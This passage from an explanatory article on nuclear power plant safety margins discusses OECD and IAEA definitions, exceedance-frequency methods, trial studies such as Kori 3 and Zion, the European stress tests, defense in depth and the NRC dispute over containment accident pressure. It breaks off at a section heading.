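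Pessimistic assumptions are part of the load calculation. Assuming that an emergency pump fails, for example, raises the calculated temperature without changing the fuel or the limit. A more realistic assumption lowers the calculated temperature, and owners have often used the difference to justify running the plant at higher power. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency points out that the plant then actually runs closer to its limits than before.

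Unused room is the distance between the calculated result and the limit. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005) calls safety margin "a fuzzy term". It uses "licensing margin" for this distance and "barrier margin" for the distance from the limit to the actual failure of the barrier. Owners may generally use up all of the licensing margin. The barrier margin is usually based on general studies of a fuel type or a group of similar plants, so it may not appear in an individual plant's safety analysis.

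Experts disagree about whether using up the licensing margin makes a plant less safe. Suppose a power increase raises the cladding temperature in some accident from 800 to 850 °C. By the 2007 report's definition, the plant has lost no safety margin, because the probability of passing 1204 °C is negligible before and after. The agency acknowledges that some researchers would call the 50-degree rise an erosion of margin. Their concern is unfounded if the limit is sound and the calculation is accurate. But the lost 50 degrees would have helped if the calculation is badly wrong, so their view is reasonable for a plant whose models have had little testing.

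A plant also has many margins, one for every way each of its barriers can fail. Engineers cannot simply add them, because they can have different units, such as degrees for cladding temperature and kilopascals for containment pressure. Viktorov, in *Safety margins in deterministic safety analysis*, treats the overall margin as a combination of several components. Combining the margins into one measure requires a calculation across many accident sequences.

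### The IAEA's definitions

*Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), defines a safety margin as the difference or ratio between the value at which a system or component fails and the actual value in the plant. Because engineers often know neither value precisely, the report uses a practical definition based on the difference between the regulator's acceptance criterion and the calculated result.

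The IAEA's practical definition measures unused room, the distance from the calculated peak to the limit, while the OECD agency's safety margin is the distance from the limit to failure. The same change can increase one and reduce the other. In the containment example, the owner could justify raising the limit from 300 to 325 kilopascals to allow a calculated peak of 309. Unused room would grow from 9 kilopascals to 16, while the OECD agency's margin, measured to the estimated failure pressure of 700, would shrink from 400 to 375.

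The IAEA report distinguishes its practical margin from the distance to failure. At a calculated cladding temperature of 1200 °C, the rounded limit the report uses, no practical margin remains, but the fuel may still be in a shape that water can cool. The report treats the loss of that shape as the real safety limit for the fuel. It also says that regulators may require a minimum margin below the acceptance criterion, whereas the two-part test in Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets none.

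The 2003 report also defines a "probabilistic safety margin" as the difference between a regulator's risk target and the calculated risk. The hypothetical plant, with a CDF of 60 in a million and a benchmark of 100 in a million, would have a probabilistic margin of 40 in a million. Because this margin comes from the PRA itself, it cannot serve as the separate check that the guide's third principle requires.

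In *A 'New' Vision for Nuclear Reactor Safety*, D'Auria, Glaeser and Kim start from nearly the same definition as the IAEA report, but they extend the term to matters such as the likelihood of an accident. They also propose that plants monitor their margins continuously. As the term broadens, a regulator has to be more specific about which margin a rule protects.

The 2003 report recorded the results of a meeting and was not a safety standard. The IAEA's current guide, *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), recommends that analysts show that a plant meets acceptance criteria with adequate margins. IAEA requirements use "shall" and guides use "should", so this is a recommendation on how to meet the requirements.

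### Cliff-edge effects

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the IAEA strengthened its requirements on margins. According to lecture slides from Tokai University (2025), the changes to its requirements for safety assessment included margins against external events, such as earthquakes and floods, and against cliff-edge effects. A cliff-edge effect occurs when a slight worsening of conditions makes the outcome suddenly much worse.

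Suppose a plant has a flood wall six meters high, with both of its diesel generators behind it at ground level. A flood of 5.9 meters does no damage, but one of 6.1 meters disables both diesels at once. If that flood also cuts the outside power supply, the pumps have no electricity. If the owner had put one diesel on a hill, the higher flood would have disabled only the other. The plant's margin against a 5.5-meter design flood would still be half a meter, measured to the top of the wall, but a flood over the wall would do much less harm.

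Engineers can therefore learn little about safety from the size of a gap unless they also know what happens beyond it. The cladding limit of 1204 °C takes this into account because it is below the temperature at which oxidation runs away, which is a kind of cliff edge. Flood and earthquake loads are harder to bound than a temperature inside the reactor, because the worst event on record may not be the worst possible.

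The IAEA's design requirements call for adequate margins to avoid cliff-edge effects, according to another set of slides from Tokai University (2025). They require equipment that provides the final protection against a large or early release of radioactive material to have margins even for hazards more severe than those the designers selected. *Evaluation of design robustness of nuclear installations against external hazards*, the engineering consultancy SGH's summary of an IAEA publication, describes a method for providing such margins. Engineers work out how much margin a plant needs above its design earthquake, extend the approach to other hazards and identify failures that would happen abruptly, which need special consideration.

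### Stacked pessimistic assumptions

Citing a study group that reported to the American Physical Society in 1975, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warns that a combination of conservative assumptions "cannot be proven to lead to a conservative prediction". Reactor designers in the 1970s often answered doubts about safety by pointing to the number of pessimistic assumptions in their calculations, reasoning that pessimism at every step must give a pessimistic result.

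One reason is that plants do not respond in proportion to each assumption. Suppose that assuming more heat from the fuel raises the calculated peak temperature by 60 degrees, and assuming a weaker emergency pump raises it by 40. Both together might raise it by only 30 degrees, rather than 100, if they make the pressure rise fast enough to trigger a backup system several minutes earlier. Adding either pessimistic assumption to the other would then lower the calculated peak temperature.

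An assumption can also be pessimistic for one limit and optimistic for another. Assuming that the containment walls absorb little heat raises the calculated containment pressure, which is pessimistic for the containment. But higher pressure helps emergency water refill the core, so the same assumption is optimistic for the cladding temperature. The IAEA therefore tells analysts to choose a separate set of pessimistic inputs for each acceptance criterion. This deals with conflicts between limits, but assumptions can still interact within a single calculation.

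Engineers also test their assumptions in experiments much smaller than a reactor, and they cannot prove that an assumption that is pessimistic at that scale is still pessimistic at full scale. Even so, the OECD agency expects the older Appendix K methods to give higher temperatures than a realistic calculation with its uncertainty added, although it concedes that nobody can strictly prove this.

Realistic calculations avoid some of these problems. Analysts use their best model, draw the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges and repeat the calculation. With 59 runs, they can be 95 percent confident that the highest temperature they obtain is above at least 95 percent of the temperatures the model could produce. Each run has a 95 percent chance of falling within the lowest 95 percent, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. They do not need to know in advance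 which combination of inputs is worst, because the model calculates how the inputs interact in each run.

The 95 percent confidence applies only to the model and ranges that the analysts chose, and those choices affect the result. The IAEA reports that when specialists applied five uncertainty methods to the same small pipe break in a Japanese test facility, their evaluations of the cladding temperature differed significantly. A physical effect missing from the model would also be missing from all 59 runs. The gap between the limit and the onset of damage protects against such an effect, as does any room below the limit that the owner has not used.

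## Measuring margins: the OECD framework and the European stress tests

In the decade before 2007, many nuclear plant owners used up some of the margin below their plants' limits. Economic pressure and the deregulation of electricity markets pushed them to get more out of existing reactors, so they raised power levels, left fuel in the core longer and planned to run plants past their original lifetimes. Such changes often make a plant respond more sharply to the event that starts an accident. A committee of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency named the possible erosion of safety margins as a research topic in 1998. In December 2003 the agency approved a Safety Margins Action Plan, under which specialists from 15 countries and the IAEA spent three years looking for a way to measure the loss of margin.

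They worried that a plant could comply with every rule and still lose margin. A series of small changes, each made without its own full analysis, can take a plant far from its original design, and their combined effect may be larger than the sum of the separate effects.

Neither of the two methods of safety analysis could measure the safety margin of a plant as a whole. *The Problem of Safety Margin Assessment within the Risk-Informed Regulation* (Izquierdo Rocha, Hortal Reymundo and colleagues, 2017), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, explains that design basis analysis covers only a few prescribed accidents, while a PRA covers many more but classes the milder ones as "success" and does not analyze them in detail. Most guides on risk-informed regulation have nevertheless followed Regulatory Guide 1.174 in requiring enough safety margin.

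### From accident sequences to a yearly frequency

An ordinary PRA sorts each accident sequence into success or core damage. In reality a sequence is a family of accidents. The break may be somewhat larger or smaller and the crew somewhat faster or slower, and a few members of a "successful" family may still overheat the fuel. The OECD agency's method replaces the yes-or-no answer with a fraction:

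1. List the accident sequences that the change could affect, including those outside the design basis.
2. For each sequence, run a realistic computer model many times with varied inputs. The results form a load distribution, such as a curve of possible peak cladding temperatures.
3. Find the exceedance probability, the share of that distribution above the safety limit.
4. Multiply it by how often the sequence should occur. The product is an exceedance frequency, in events per year.
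5. Add up the exceedance frequencies of all the sequences, once for the original plant and once for the changed plant. The difference is the loss of margin.

The method gives every margin the same unit, so engineers can add the yearly frequency of exceeding a temperature limit to the yearly frequency of exceeding a pressure limit.

The agency illustrates the method with a simplified reactor whose owner wants two changes to an emergency system that replaces lost coolant. The owner would test the system less often, which would make it fail slightly more often, and would reduce the amount of water it injects. The first and last rows below are the agency's figures, and the middle rows apply each change separately.

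| Version of the plant | Sequence frequency per year | Exceedance probability | Exceedance frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 in 100,000 | 50% | 2.5 in 100,000 |
| Less testing only | 6 in 100,000 | 50% | 3 in 100,000 |
| Less water only | 5 in 100,000 | 75% | 3.75 in 100,000 |
| Both changes | 6 in 100,000 | 75% | 4.5 in 100,000 |

Measured separately against the original plant, the two changes increase CDF by 0.5 and 1.25 in 100,000, a total of 1.75. Made together, they increase it by 2 in 100,000, because the accident becomes both more frequent and more dangerous. This is twice the largest increase that the NRC staff would normally consider.

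The agency converts an exceedance frequency to a CDF by assuming that a barrier fails as soon as its safety variable passes the limit. It calls this potentially the most contentious step in the method. With the invented cladding figures used earlier, the assumption would overstate the damage about tenfold. The agency defends it by arguing that regulators set limits low partly to cope with "unknown unknowns", which matter as much in a risk calculation as in a design basis one. But it accepts that some limits are too cautious for this purpose. For instance, the design limit on containment pressure may be far below the pressure at which a containment would really fail, and analysts might reasonably choose a higher value, so the measured margin also depends on their judgement.

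An exceedance probability of 10 percent can also mean two things. One in ten such accidents might exceed the limit because pipe breaks vary. Or engineers might be 90 percent sure that none would and 10 percent sure that all would, because they are unsure of their model of how steam cools the fuel. In the second case, every plant with the same fuel would share the problem. The agency wants analysts to separate the two by running one calculation inside another. The outer calculation varies the things engineers don't know, and the inner one works out how often accidents would exceed the limit for each set of values. The result is a range of frequencies instead of a single one.

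Analysts use 59 computer runs for one design basis accident, but repeating them for every sequence in a PRA would take an impractical amount of computing. The agency therefore accepts rougher methods, such as estimating the uncertainty once for a type of accident and reusing it. It reasons that the accident frequencies are too uncertain for very precise temperatures to be useful.

### The sump screen trial

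The agency's first trial concerned a problem that many plant owners were trying to fix. After a pipe break, water from the reactor collects in a sump at the bottom of the containment, and emergency pumps send it back through the core. The escaping steam and water can tear insulation and paint off nearby surfaces. Screens keep this debris out of the pumps, but enough of it on a screen will choke the flow.

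A pump needs a minimum pressure at its inlet, called net positive suction head, or the water inside it starts to boil and the pump loses capacity. The pressure available is the containment pressure plus the weight of the water above the inlet, minus the water's vapor pressure and the losses in the pipes and screen. Engineers express these pressures as a height of water, and the pumps in the trial needed about 13 feet.

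The analysts compared a 125-square-foot screen, typical of pressurized-water reactors at the time, with a 1,100-square-foot screen, close to the median size that owners of the 69 such reactors in the United States planned to install. For each sequence they drew 500 sets of values for the amount of debris, the water temperature and other inputs. In a large pipe break, the pumps fell short of the pressure they needed by 6.7 feet on average with the small screen, and had 12.8 feet to spare with the large one.

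| Pipe break | Expected times per million years | Chance of losing the pumps, small screen | Chance of losing the pumps, large screen | Fall in CDF per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 70% | 18% | 2.6 |
| Medium | 40 | 17% | 0% | 6.8 |
| Small, most common sequence | 400 | 8% | 0% | 32 |
| Small, a rarer sequence | 3.3 | 20% | 0% | 0.7 |

In total, the larger screen lowered CDF by about 42 in a million per year. (The agency's text gives more than 80 percent for the large break with the small screen, where its table has 70. Using 80 would change the total by about 1 percent.)

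Small breaks account for more than three-quarters of the improvement. The large break accounts for only 6 percent, although it is the hardest on the pumps and a design basis analyst would study it first. Multiplying by frequency can thus reveal a weakness that an analysis of the worst accident would miss. However, the small breaks dominate only because their frequency in the PRA is 80 times that of large breaks.

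The trial also showed that a single margin figure can mislead. In the large break, the results spread about 15 feet to either side of the average, mostly because of uncertainty about the water temperature. The agency notes that an analyst who used the average temperature could report a margin of 0.4 feet even though the pumps had, in effect, a 50 percent chance of failing.

None of these numbers describes a real plant. The analysts used generic values and left out some effects, such as debris that gets past the screen and causes problems downstream. The agency warns readers not to draw safety conclusions from these results.

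### The Kori 3 power uprate

A change that keeps the whole load distribution well below the limit, such as the rise from 800 to 850 °C mentioned earlier, has almost no effect on any total calculated with this method. With a standard deviation of 60 degrees, the probability of exceeding 1204 °C would rise from about 1 in 100 billion to 2 in a billion. The agency says that engineers could measure such a loss of margin, but judging whether it is acceptable would require new criteria, which the agency did not propose.

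In the second trial, the Korean participants measured how a planned 4.5 percent power increase at unit 3 of the Kori plant in South Korea would affect the safety margin. For each accident sequence, they ran their model 59 times at the old power and 59 times at the new. They then divided the distance from the average peak temperature to the limit by the standard deviation of the results.

| Accident | Expected times per million years | Average peak, before and after | Standard deviations below the limit, before and after |
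|---|---|---|---|
| Large break | 5 | 847 °C, 860 °C | 58.8, 47.1 |
| Small break, most common sequence | 498 | 613 °C, 660 °C | 196.5, 98.8 |
| Small break, high-pressure injection fails early | 0.15 | 819 °C, 887 °C | 5.1, 3.3 |

The average distance to the limit in the most common small break shrank by only 8 percent, but the margin halved because the standard deviation rose from 3 degrees to 5.5. Both standard deviations are implausibly small as measures of total uncertainty, because the analysts varied only five inputs, including the heat from the fuel and the flow through the break, and left out errors elsewhere in the model. With a standard deviation of 60 degrees, the same sequence would have a margin of about 9 after the power increase instead of 98.8. A regulator could use the Korean figures to see whether the margin had grown or shrunk, but not to estimate a probability of failure.

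The analysts then averaged the small-break sequences, weighting each by its frequency, and found that the margin fell from 195.7 standard deviations to 98.4. This average barely reflects the sequence in the bottom row of the table, which is so rare that it gets only 0.03 percent of the weight. If the temperatures in that sequence follow a normal distribution, its chance of exceeding the limit rose from about 1 in 7 million to 5 in 10,000, but its exceedance frequency is less than 1 in 10 billion per year.

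### The follow-up at Zion

In June 2007 the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency set up a second group to test the method on a larger problem. The group's final report, *Safety Margin Evaluation* (2011), covers a study of Zion, a plant in Illinois, under a hypothetical 10 percent power increase combined with a change the NRC had proposed to its rules for analyzing a loss of coolant. According to the agency's *Task Group on Safety Margin Applications and Assessment (SM2A)*, the members defined the plant's original condition, chose accident sequences from event trees, and calculated the temperatures and their uncertainties. They mainly wanted to find out whether the method was practical.

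Each participant took one event tree. The Spanish team analyzed the loss of the system that supplies cooling water to the plant's own equipment. Izquierdo Rocha and colleagues write that their version of the method treats the timing of events, such as operator actions, as uncertain and has a computer generate the tree's branches as the simulated accident unfolds. Timing matters in a power increase because hotter fuel leaves the crew less time to act. Restoring cooling after 40 minutes might save the core at the old power but come too late at the new one. A conventional tree with a single branch for "crew succeeds" would treat both cases alike.

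Chen, Lee and Lin later applied the method to a small pipe break and a 5 percent power increase at Taiwan's Maanshan plant in *Quantitative Analysis of Safety Margin Reduced by Power Uprate in SBLOCA*.

### Whether the measured margin is independent of the risk figure

Regulatory Guide 1.174 calls for sufficient safety margins and for any increase in risk to be small. If a regulator measures margins by exceedance frequency, it is doubtful that the margin requirement still adds anything to the limit on risk increases.

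In the previous section's invented pipe break, the peak cladding temperature had a mean of 1000 °C and a standard deviation of 60 °C. If a power increase raises the mean to 1050 °C, the probability of exceeding the temperature limit rises about fifteenfold, from about 0.0003 to 0.005. But if the PRA estimates that the sequence occurs once in 100,000 years, the exceedance frequency rises by only about 5 in 100 million per year, a twentieth of the increase in CDF that the NRC's guide calls very small.

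The rarer the sequence, the less the measured margin restricts the owner. Suppose the regulator accepts any change that adds less than 1 in a million per year:

| How often the PRA expects the sequence | Exceedance probability the owner could reach | Highest acceptable mean peak temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 years | 1% | 1065 °C |
| Once in 100,000 years | 10% | 1127 °C |
| Once in a million years | 100% | No maximum |

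In the bottom row, the owner could let the temperature exceed 1204 °C in every such accident and still meet the guideline. In the other rows, the permitted temperature depends on the accident frequency estimated in the PRA, so an error in that estimate changes both the risk figure and the margin. If the sequence in the middle row really occurs once in 1,000 years, the 50-degree rise adds about 5 in a million per year, a hundred times the calculated amount. A sequence the analysts never thought of adds nothing to the calculated total, however little margin the plant has against it.

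The margin remains partly independent of the risk target. The safety limit still lies below the onset of damage, which gives some protection against unknown ways in which cladding can fail. A regulator could also require the exceedance probability, before it is multiplied by a frequency, to stay below, say, 5 percent however rare the accident. The owner in the bottom row would not have met that requirement.

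Such a rule could not cover every sequence in a PRA, though. In many of them, several safety systems fail at once and the core overheats whatever the owner does. The regulator would have to decide which sequences the rule applied to. If it chose them by frequency, the PRA would again determine where the margin mattered, and if it used engineering judgement, it would end up with something close to the old list of design basis accidents.

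The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency presented the method as an addition to existing tools and did not propose to abolish that list. The method was meant for cases where traditional analysis cannot show enough margin, or where a change improves some margins and reduces others. It suits that purpose because a regulator needs a common unit to compare a gain in one place with a loss in another. It is a poor replacement for Principle 3, however, because its result is another risk figure.

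### Reporting distance and probability separately

*Integrated Safety Margin Quantification* (Yu, Zhang and Labeau, 2026) presents a more recent method that reports three results instead of combining them into one number: the distance from the calculated temperature to the limit, the probability of staying under the limit, and the worst combination of conditions the analysis can find.

They tested the method on a break three to eight inches across in a generic pressurized-water reactor. The usual limit is about 1200 °C, but their model divides the core too coarsely to show local hot spots, so they used 600 °C instead. They varied 46 inputs in a first set of runs to find the influential ones. A PRA supplied the probability that each set of emergency pumps would be available.

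No simulation exceeded the limit when at least one high-pressure pump train was working. When only the two low-pressure trains were working, the probability of staying under the limit was 0.8333. This happens in 0.12 percent of cases, so the probability over all cases was 0.9998. A regulator who saw only the overall figure would not know that the plant has a one in six chance of exceeding the limit when no high-pressure pump is available.

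To find the worst case, the analysts train a machine-learning model on the simulation results, use it to estimate how each input affects the peak temperature, and combine the least favorable values. The smallest breaks turned out to be the worst. If the inputs are independent, the five chosen values have an estimated combined probability of about 4 in 100,000, given that the high-pressure pumps have already failed. Reviewers can examine this case directly, whereas a frequency-weighted total would hide it.

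The distance figure would also register the change from 800 to 850 °C. However, it can rise when a plant becomes less safe, because Yu and colleagues average the distance only over the cases that stay under the limit. Suppose nine of ten equally likely cases are 300 degrees below the limit and the tenth is 10 degrees below, for an average of 271. If a power increase pushes only the tenth case over the limit, the average distance rises to 300 while the probability of staying under the limit falls from 100 to 90 percent. A regulator therefore has to read both figures together.

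The paper doesn't set acceptance criteria for how short the distance or how bad the worst case can be. It also takes its pump configurations from the success branches of a PRA's event tree, so anything missing from that tree is missing from its analysis too.

### The European stress tests

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, European governments asked for stress tests of nuclear plants. *Complementary Safety margin Assessment Nuclear Power Plant Borssele* (2011), a progress report from the operator of a Dutch plant, quotes the definition of a stress test as a "targeted reassessment of the safety margins". Each operator had to work out how its plant would respond to a set of extreme situations and check the measures meant to prevent an accident or limit its effects.

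The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) and the European Commission agreed on the specifications for the stress tests in May 2011. Operators finished their assessments by the end of October, and national regulators reviewed them by the end of December. Teams from other countries then checked the regulators' reports until April 2012. The tests covered natural hazards, the loss of safety systems such as power and cooling, and the management of severe accidents. Fifteen EU countries, Switzerland and Ukraine took part. According to NEI Magazine, the reports covered 140 nuclear plants, and 70 experts took part in the peer review.

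For floods, the specification called for operators to raise the assumed water level step by step beyond the design basis and look for possible improvements. At the plant with the six-meter flood wall described earlier, the analysts would find that both diesels fail once the water passes the wall, and would then ask how long the batteries would last and what else could cool the core. Their results would be in meters and hours. They would not need to know how often a 6.1-meter flood occurs to find that it would disable both diesels, or that moving one of them uphill would help.

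The same plant might look safe under the OECD agency's method. If the estimated frequency of a flood over the wall in a PRA were once in 10 million years, the flood would add at most 1 in 10 million per year to CDF, and the shared weakness of the two diesels would barely affect the total. If the flood estimate were badly wrong, the PRA's result would be wrong too, but the finding about the diesels would still hold.

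The stress tests made some use of probabilities. ENSREG's *Compilation of recommendations and suggestions* (2012) advises regulators to consider reviewing plants against natural hazards expected once in 10,000 years, with a minimum strength for earthquakes. Probability therefore helps determine the starting point from which engineers measure the margin. The compilation also recommends thorough PRAs of how radioactive material could escape, to find weak points and decide which improvements to make first. But it adds that "low numerical risk estimates should not be used as the basis for excluding scenarios" from severe accident planning, especially where the consequences would be very high.

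Without frequencies, it is hard to say how much margin is enough. A flood half a meter above the design level might be a hundred times rarer than the design flood at one site and only twice as rare at another, so the same half meter of spare wall gives very different protection. A larger flood is also always possible. ENSREG dealt with this partly by recommending equipment that would help against many hazards, such as bunkered backup systems and mobile pumps that crews could connect quickly and that would survive general devastation around the plant. It also wanted regulators to reassess natural hazards at least every ten years, since new evidence might show that a design flood was too low.

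The peer reviewers found that the national reports generally dealt well with whether plants met their existing design basis for earthquakes and floods. In assessments beyond the design basis, countries took significantly different approaches to natural hazards and had difficulty assessing margins and cliff-edge effects. Two regulators could both report that a plant had margin against flooding but mean different things, so ENSREG asked an association of western European regulators to write common guidance.

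*Specification on the key features of efficient and integrated safety engineering process* (Linnosmaa, Alanen and colleagues, 2021) describes an EU-funded project to compare how countries determine margins against natural hazards beyond the design basis. Linnosmaa and colleagues note that each EU country has its own safety requirements, which have led to different engineering practices. They also extend the idea of a margin to human actions, where the natural measure is time. If a crew needs 40 minutes to connect a mobile pump and the core will overheat in 60, the margin is 20 minutes. A flood that disables the diesel generators could also block the road to the pump, which would reduce or eliminate that margin.

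## Defense in depth and how it differs from a margin

A flood that disables a plant's diesel generators and blocks the road to its mobile pump defeats two protections at once. A higher flood wall would increase the plant's margin against that flood. Storing the pump on high ground next to the reactor would add defense in depth, because the crew could still cool the core after water got past the wall.

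Armies used defense in depth before the nuclear industry did, setting up several lines of defense to slow an advance that might break through a single strong line. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner et al., 2016) traces the term's nuclear use to a 1957 accident study that called for "multiple lines of defense". Under that principle, the destruction of a reactor core would endanger the public only if the reactor vessel and the building around it also failed. Regulators have since defined the term in many ways, usually to suit the document they were writing.

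### The four layers

In Regulatory Guide 1.174, NRC staff divide defense in depth into four layers and describe what a license change should not do to each of them:

| Layer | Examples | What a change should not do |
|---|---|---|
| Robust design, so that the plant survives hazards and accidents rarely begin | Flood walls, dependable outside power | Make accidents significantly more likely to begin, or create significant new kinds |
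| Prevention of core damage once something has gone wrong | Diesel generators, emergency pumps | Make this equipment significantly less available or reliable |
| Containment of radioactive material after core damage | The containment, its sprays and fan coolers | Significantly weaken the containment or the equipment that supports it |
| Protection of the public after a release | A site with few neighbors, evacuation plans | Significantly weaken the ability to detect a release, warn people and move or shelter them |

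An accident has to get through the layers in order. In the event tree for the hypothetical plant, it gets past the first layer when outside power is lost. It gets past the second if both diesels also fail and the crew acts too late, and past the third if containment fails early. People living nearby then depend on a prompt warning and a clear road out.

The staff values the layers especially as protection against unforeseen failures, which neither traditional margin calculations nor the PRA includes.

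### One strong barrier or several weak ones

Suppose one plant has a single barrier that can withstand three times the highest calculated accident pressure. Another has three barriers, one inside the other, and each can withstand only 10 percent more than that pressure. If the true pressure is 50 percent higher than calculated, the single barrier holds. The three weaker barriers may all fail, because each one that breaks exposes the next to nearly the same pressure. But if a maintenance worker leaves a valve open in one barrier, the first plant leaks at any pressure, while the second still has two intact barriers.

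Extra strength is therefore a poor substitute for a second barrier when the likeliest failures have nothing to do with pressure. Suppose that in an accident a barrier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting and a 1 in 100 chance of leaking through an open valve:

| Design | Expected releases per 1,000 accidents |
|---|---|
| One barrier | 11 |
| One barrier, too strong to burst | 10 |
| Two ordinary barriers that fail independently | 0.12 |
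| Two ordinary barriers, where a tenth of the valve errors affect both | 1.1 |

In the bottom row, the same crew might have followed the same faulty instruction at both valves. This is a common-cause failure, and it makes the pair of barriers nine times worse than an independent pair. Drouin and colleagues compare a ship with four fairly reliable engines to a ship with one very reliable engine. The four-engine ship is less likely to lose all its engines, especially if they are of different types.

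A margin is how far a barrier is from failing, while defense in depth is the protection that remains after it fails. A plant can have plenty of one and little of the other, so the NRC's guide has a separate principle for each.

### The seven considerations

An owner who follows the guide should address seven considerations, if only to explain briefly why the change does not affect some of them. They fall into four groups by purpose:

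| Purpose | Considerations, with the guide's numbering |
|---|---|
| Keep every layer effective | 1. A reasonable balance among the layers |
| Avoid depending too much on people | 2. No overreliance on programs and procedures in place of equipment; 6. Sufficient defense against human errors |
| Keep protections from failing together | 3. Redundancy, independence and diversity; 4. Defense against common-cause failures; 5. Multiple barriers against the release of radioactive material |
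| Catch what the others miss | 7. The intent of the plant's design criteria |

The owner has to show that the change does not significantly weaken any of the four layers. The layers do not have to be equally strong to be reasonably balanced.

The NRC staff prefers equipment to procedures. To replace an automatic valve with a manual one, for example, an owner has to show that the plant would not rely too much on the operator who closes it. The staff may consider the reliance excessive if a lapse by the operator could stop safety equipment from working. The owner should also check whether the change gives operators important new tasks without evidence that they would perform them reliably, or makes existing errors more likely by adding to their workload.

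Redundancy means having duplicates, such as a second diesel generator. Independence means the duplicates do not share supports, such as a fuel tank. Diversity means they work on different principles or come from different manufacturers, so a design fault in one is less likely to affect the other. How much of each a system needs depends on how often the plant would need the system and how bad the consequences of its failure would be, with an allowance for uncertainty.

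For common-cause failures, the owner asks whether the change introduces a new shared cause of failure, makes an existing one more likely, creates a new link between components, or weakens an existing defense. If bad fuel could stop both diesels, the owner can defend against the cause by testing every delivery, or against the link by giving each diesel its own tank and supplier.

The barriers in the fifth consideration are the fuel cladding, the vessel and pipes that hold the coolant, and the containment. Engineers design the containment to withstand a complete break of the largest coolant pipe, so that a failure of the second barrier does not destroy the third. The seventh consideration refers to the minimum design requirements in a plant's licensing basis, many of which exist to provide defense in depth.

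None of the seven considerations sets a minimum level of defense in depth. The staff presumes that the existing plant has enough and asks whether the change would significantly reduce it. If an owner made five requests that each weakened a layer slightly, every request after the first could be compared with an already weakened plant. According to NRC's *Defense-in-Depth Observations and Detailed History*, earlier documents largely agree on why plants need defense in depth and how to provide it. They propose many tests of whether a plant has enough, such as whether containment would fail in fewer than 1 of 100 core damage accidents, but the staff's summary of what the documents agree on does not include a test.

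### What a PRA can and cannot support

The NRC staff accepts PRA results as evidence that the layers remain in balance, but not as the only evidence.

Suppose the owner of the hypothetical plant improves its power supply, which cuts CDF from 60 to 30 in a million per year, and wants to retire some of the containment sprays in exchange. Without them, the containment would fail early in one in five core damage accidents instead of one in ten. LERF stays at 6 in a million per year, because there are half as many core damage accidents and each is twice as likely to cause a large early release. The change satisfies Principle 4, but the containment layer is much weaker. In an accident missing from the PRA, the better power supply might not help, and the plant would need the sprays it had retired.

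The PRA matters more for redundancy. An owner who wants to give up a backup system should show that doing so would not significantly increase risk, and a PRA is the natural way to show it.

PRAs also include some types of common-cause failure, but the staff still expects a qualitative answer to the four questions. Suppose the owner wants one team to service both diesels on the same day. If the analysts took the 1 in 100 chance of losing both diesels from industry averages, the plan would not change the calculated CDF. A reviewer who asks whether the plan creates a new link between the diesels would see that the team could make the same mistake on both.

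### Emergency pumps that rely on containment pressure

A long dispute within the NRC concerned a link between the containment and the fuel cladding. The emergency pumps that recirculate water after a large pipe break, like the pumps in the sump screen trial, need enough pressure at their inlets. Escaping steam raises the pressure in the containment, and many plant owners count on this containment accident pressure to keep the pumps working. If the containment leaked badly, the pressure would drop, the pumps could fail and the cladding could overheat. The same leak would then let radioactive material out.

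Suppose the pumps need pressure equivalent to 20 feet of water, and at the plant's original power they have 26 feet without counting accident pressure. A power increase makes the water hotter, which cuts the 26 feet to 14, so the other 6 have to come from accident pressure. In the calculation, the pumps still have the 20 feet they need, so the owner can meet the limit. But core cooling now depends on the containment not leaking, so the plant has lost some defense in depth.

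The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised the issue in the late 1960s. In 1970 regulators advised owners to count only the pressure present before an accident, according to NRC's *The Use of Containment Accident Pressure in Reactor Safety Analysis*, but they did not apply this to plants already licensed. In 1992, a relief valve at Sweden's Barsebäck plant opened when it should not have and dislodged insulation, which clogged the strainers in front of the emergency pumps. Later research showed that debris could obstruct the flow much more than engineers had predicted, and some US owners then asked to count accident pressure. Power increases led to more requests. By 2011, 79 of the 104 US reactors did not meet the 1970 position.

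In June 1997 the committee told the NRC that allowing some reliance on accident pressure was not acceptable. That December it accepted the practice but urged the staff to examine more kinds of accident. It later supported power increases at Vermont Yankee and Browns Ferry after discussing the plants' use of accident pressure, but repeated that it had historically opposed a general approval of the practice.

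In 2010, with two requests for power increases on hold, the Commission told the staff to explain where it and the committee disagreed. The staff's reply, SECY-11-0014, came from the agency's executive director for operations. Borchardt (2011), in *Use of Containment Accident Pressure in Analyzing Emergency Core Cooling System*, described three disagreements:

| Question | Advisory committee | NRC staff |
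|---|---|---|
| Must the containment and core cooling be independent? | Yes, as a basic element of defense in depth | No regulation requires it |
| Must each owner supply a risk analysis? | Yes, covering fires, earthquakes and operator errors | Only in special circumstances that cast doubt on adequate protection |
| Must the owner first show that new equipment would be impractical? | Yes | No. The staff judges the safety of a proposal and not whether the owner had alternatives |

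The staff conceded that relying on accident pressure could reduce defense in depth. But it pointed out that many plants already need an intact containment to hold the water the pumps use. It also cited an IAEA publication's position that barriers should be more reliable when they are not fully independent, and it had considerable evidence that containments are reliable.

In 217 leak tests at 101 reactors, nobody had found a leak large enough to cause a large early release. Scale models of containments had failed only at roughly two to five times their design pressure. The boiling water reactors in question also fill their containments with nitrogen, so operators would probably notice a serious leak because they would have to supply extra nitrogen. The scale models are evidence of margin, but a containment that is hard to burst can still leak through an open valve or a corroded liner. Inspectors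 had found several corroded liners, some rusted through, although the leakage was very small.

Licensees had tested pumps with too little inlet pressure. At Quad Cities and Dresden, a pump ran for an hour at a time and had only minor scratches. At Browns Ferry, pumps ran acceptably at about 60 percent of the manufacturer's minimum pressure, though with severe noise. The testers did not lower the pressure to the point where output would suddenly collapse, so the results do not show how close the pumps were to failing.

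Owners of boiling water reactors also proposed replacing the pessimistic assumptions in the pump calculations with a realistic estimate and a statistical allowance for uncertainty. With realistic inputs, some plants did not need accident pressure after a pipe break. At one plant, dropping the assumption that the most damaging single equipment failure occurs was enough to remove the need. But regulators require that assumption so that a plant can cope with such a failure. The result shows that the pumps would work without accident pressure if no other equipment failed.

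### The risk figures

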